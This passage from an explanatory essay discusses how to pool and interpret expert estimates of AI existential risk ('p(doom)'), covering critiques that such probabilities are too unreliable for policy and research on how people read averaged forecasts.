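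Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the result to more pooling methods. They also examine ways to avoid the result, including rules that can give a probability outside the range of the experts' answers. The two forecasters who moved from 10% to 25% on separate evidence are an example. A reader who also started at 10% should adopt 25% after hearing either of them, but 50% after hearing both.

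A reader who would adopt a single expert's p(doom) as their own has no coherent reason to adopt the average of two. Averaging suits a reader who treats each expert's estimate as provisional until they have heard the others.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The average may be only a statistic about the experts' answers that matches nobody's belief. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such statistics. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers' records, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, and we can't use their past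 scores to decide whose judgement to trust about such a rare event.

By one estimate, telling a perfect forecaster from one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1% would take about 100 million forecasts with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Averaging forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because most forecasters may share the same bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, owes them a justification that doesn't rest on beliefs they could reasonably reject. They call survey averages without supporting reasons "misinformative" but see a role for forecasts of AI milestones.

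One of their reasons for suspecting exaggeration is weak. They argue that uncertain forecasters should report the high end of their range because the log score penalizes underestimates of rare events so severely. But they concede in a footnote that the best answer is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should report about 1%, which isn't an exaggeration, because they should use the same number for a bet.

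Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument is a good reason not to treat a survey's 5% like an insurer's estimate. But a government still has to decide whether to act. If it refuses to spend 1 unit on preventing a loss of 50, it acts as if the risk were below 2%, whether or not it names a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high, and how, given so much uncertainty, anyone can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but that doesn't show that the risk is low.

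Expert concern can also be evidence of AI risk even if it doesn't measure that risk. If AI researchers would worry more if AI were dangerous than if it were safe, their worry should raise a reader's estimate of the risk, though the survey alone doesn't show by how much.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but would ask for more than a probability. Suppose three sides of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank. Someone who generalises from those sides would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

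Lohn therefore suggests asking experts how certain they are of a catastrophe, how certain they are that there won't be one, and how much they don't know. Answers of 25%, 75% and 0% correspond to a probability of 25%, but so do answers of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. A survey that collects only probabilities can't distinguish an expert who thinks the evidence is complete from one who has hardly any. Policymakers would still have to decide how to act when an expert knows so little, much as they would with a wide credal set.

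Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which even a well-supported estimate of the overall risk doesn't show. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, one expert may say 5% because they consider AI fairly safe, and another because they expect strict regulation to cut a 50% risk to 5%. Their average is 5%, but they disagree widely about what the risk would be without the regulation.

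### How people read an average

Oktar and Lombrozo, in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*, review research on how people respond to polls, ratings and other summaries of opinion. They point out that the same mean or median can come from many different distributions. They describe such summaries as mostly "higher-order" evidence, which bears on whether your own reasoning is reliable and only indirectly on the question itself. A reader who sees only a survey's average has to judge the respondents' expertise, because the survey doesn't give their arguments.

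In the experiments that Oktar and Lombrozo review, people generally gave more weight to larger and more reliable groups. But they often made too little allowance for opinions that came from the same source, and in some studies they made none. Strueder and Windschitl describe earlier research that found the same weakness when people combined numerical forecasts. A reader may therefore give too much weight to 1,321 answers, which could be worth only about ten independent ones if the respondents' errors are even slightly correlated.

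The format of forecasts also affects how people combine them. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisers both gave a probability of 60%, people typically averaged the forecasts and stayed near 60%. When both advisers called an event "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that it was "very likely". So readers may average experts' numbers but treat agreement in words as a reason for more confidence, although the right method depends on how much evidence the experts share, not on how they express it.

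People can also read the same number very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for a probability about a thousand times lower.

Often, though, other people's opinions hardly change a reader's mind. In a study of 96 controversies in science, politics, morality and religion, participants learned how many people disagreed with them, which was usually more than they had thought. About three quarters didn't change their beliefs at all. Telling people about a scientific consensus shifts their beliefs by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations on average, and the low end is about two points on a typical 100-point scale. Most of these studies took place in the United States and none concerns p(doom), so readers of AI surveys may react differently.

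An organiser who reports the spread of answers along with the average won't necessarily lose readers' trust. In some areas, such as sports predictions, people find a claim more persuasive when it comes with a measure of uncertainty.
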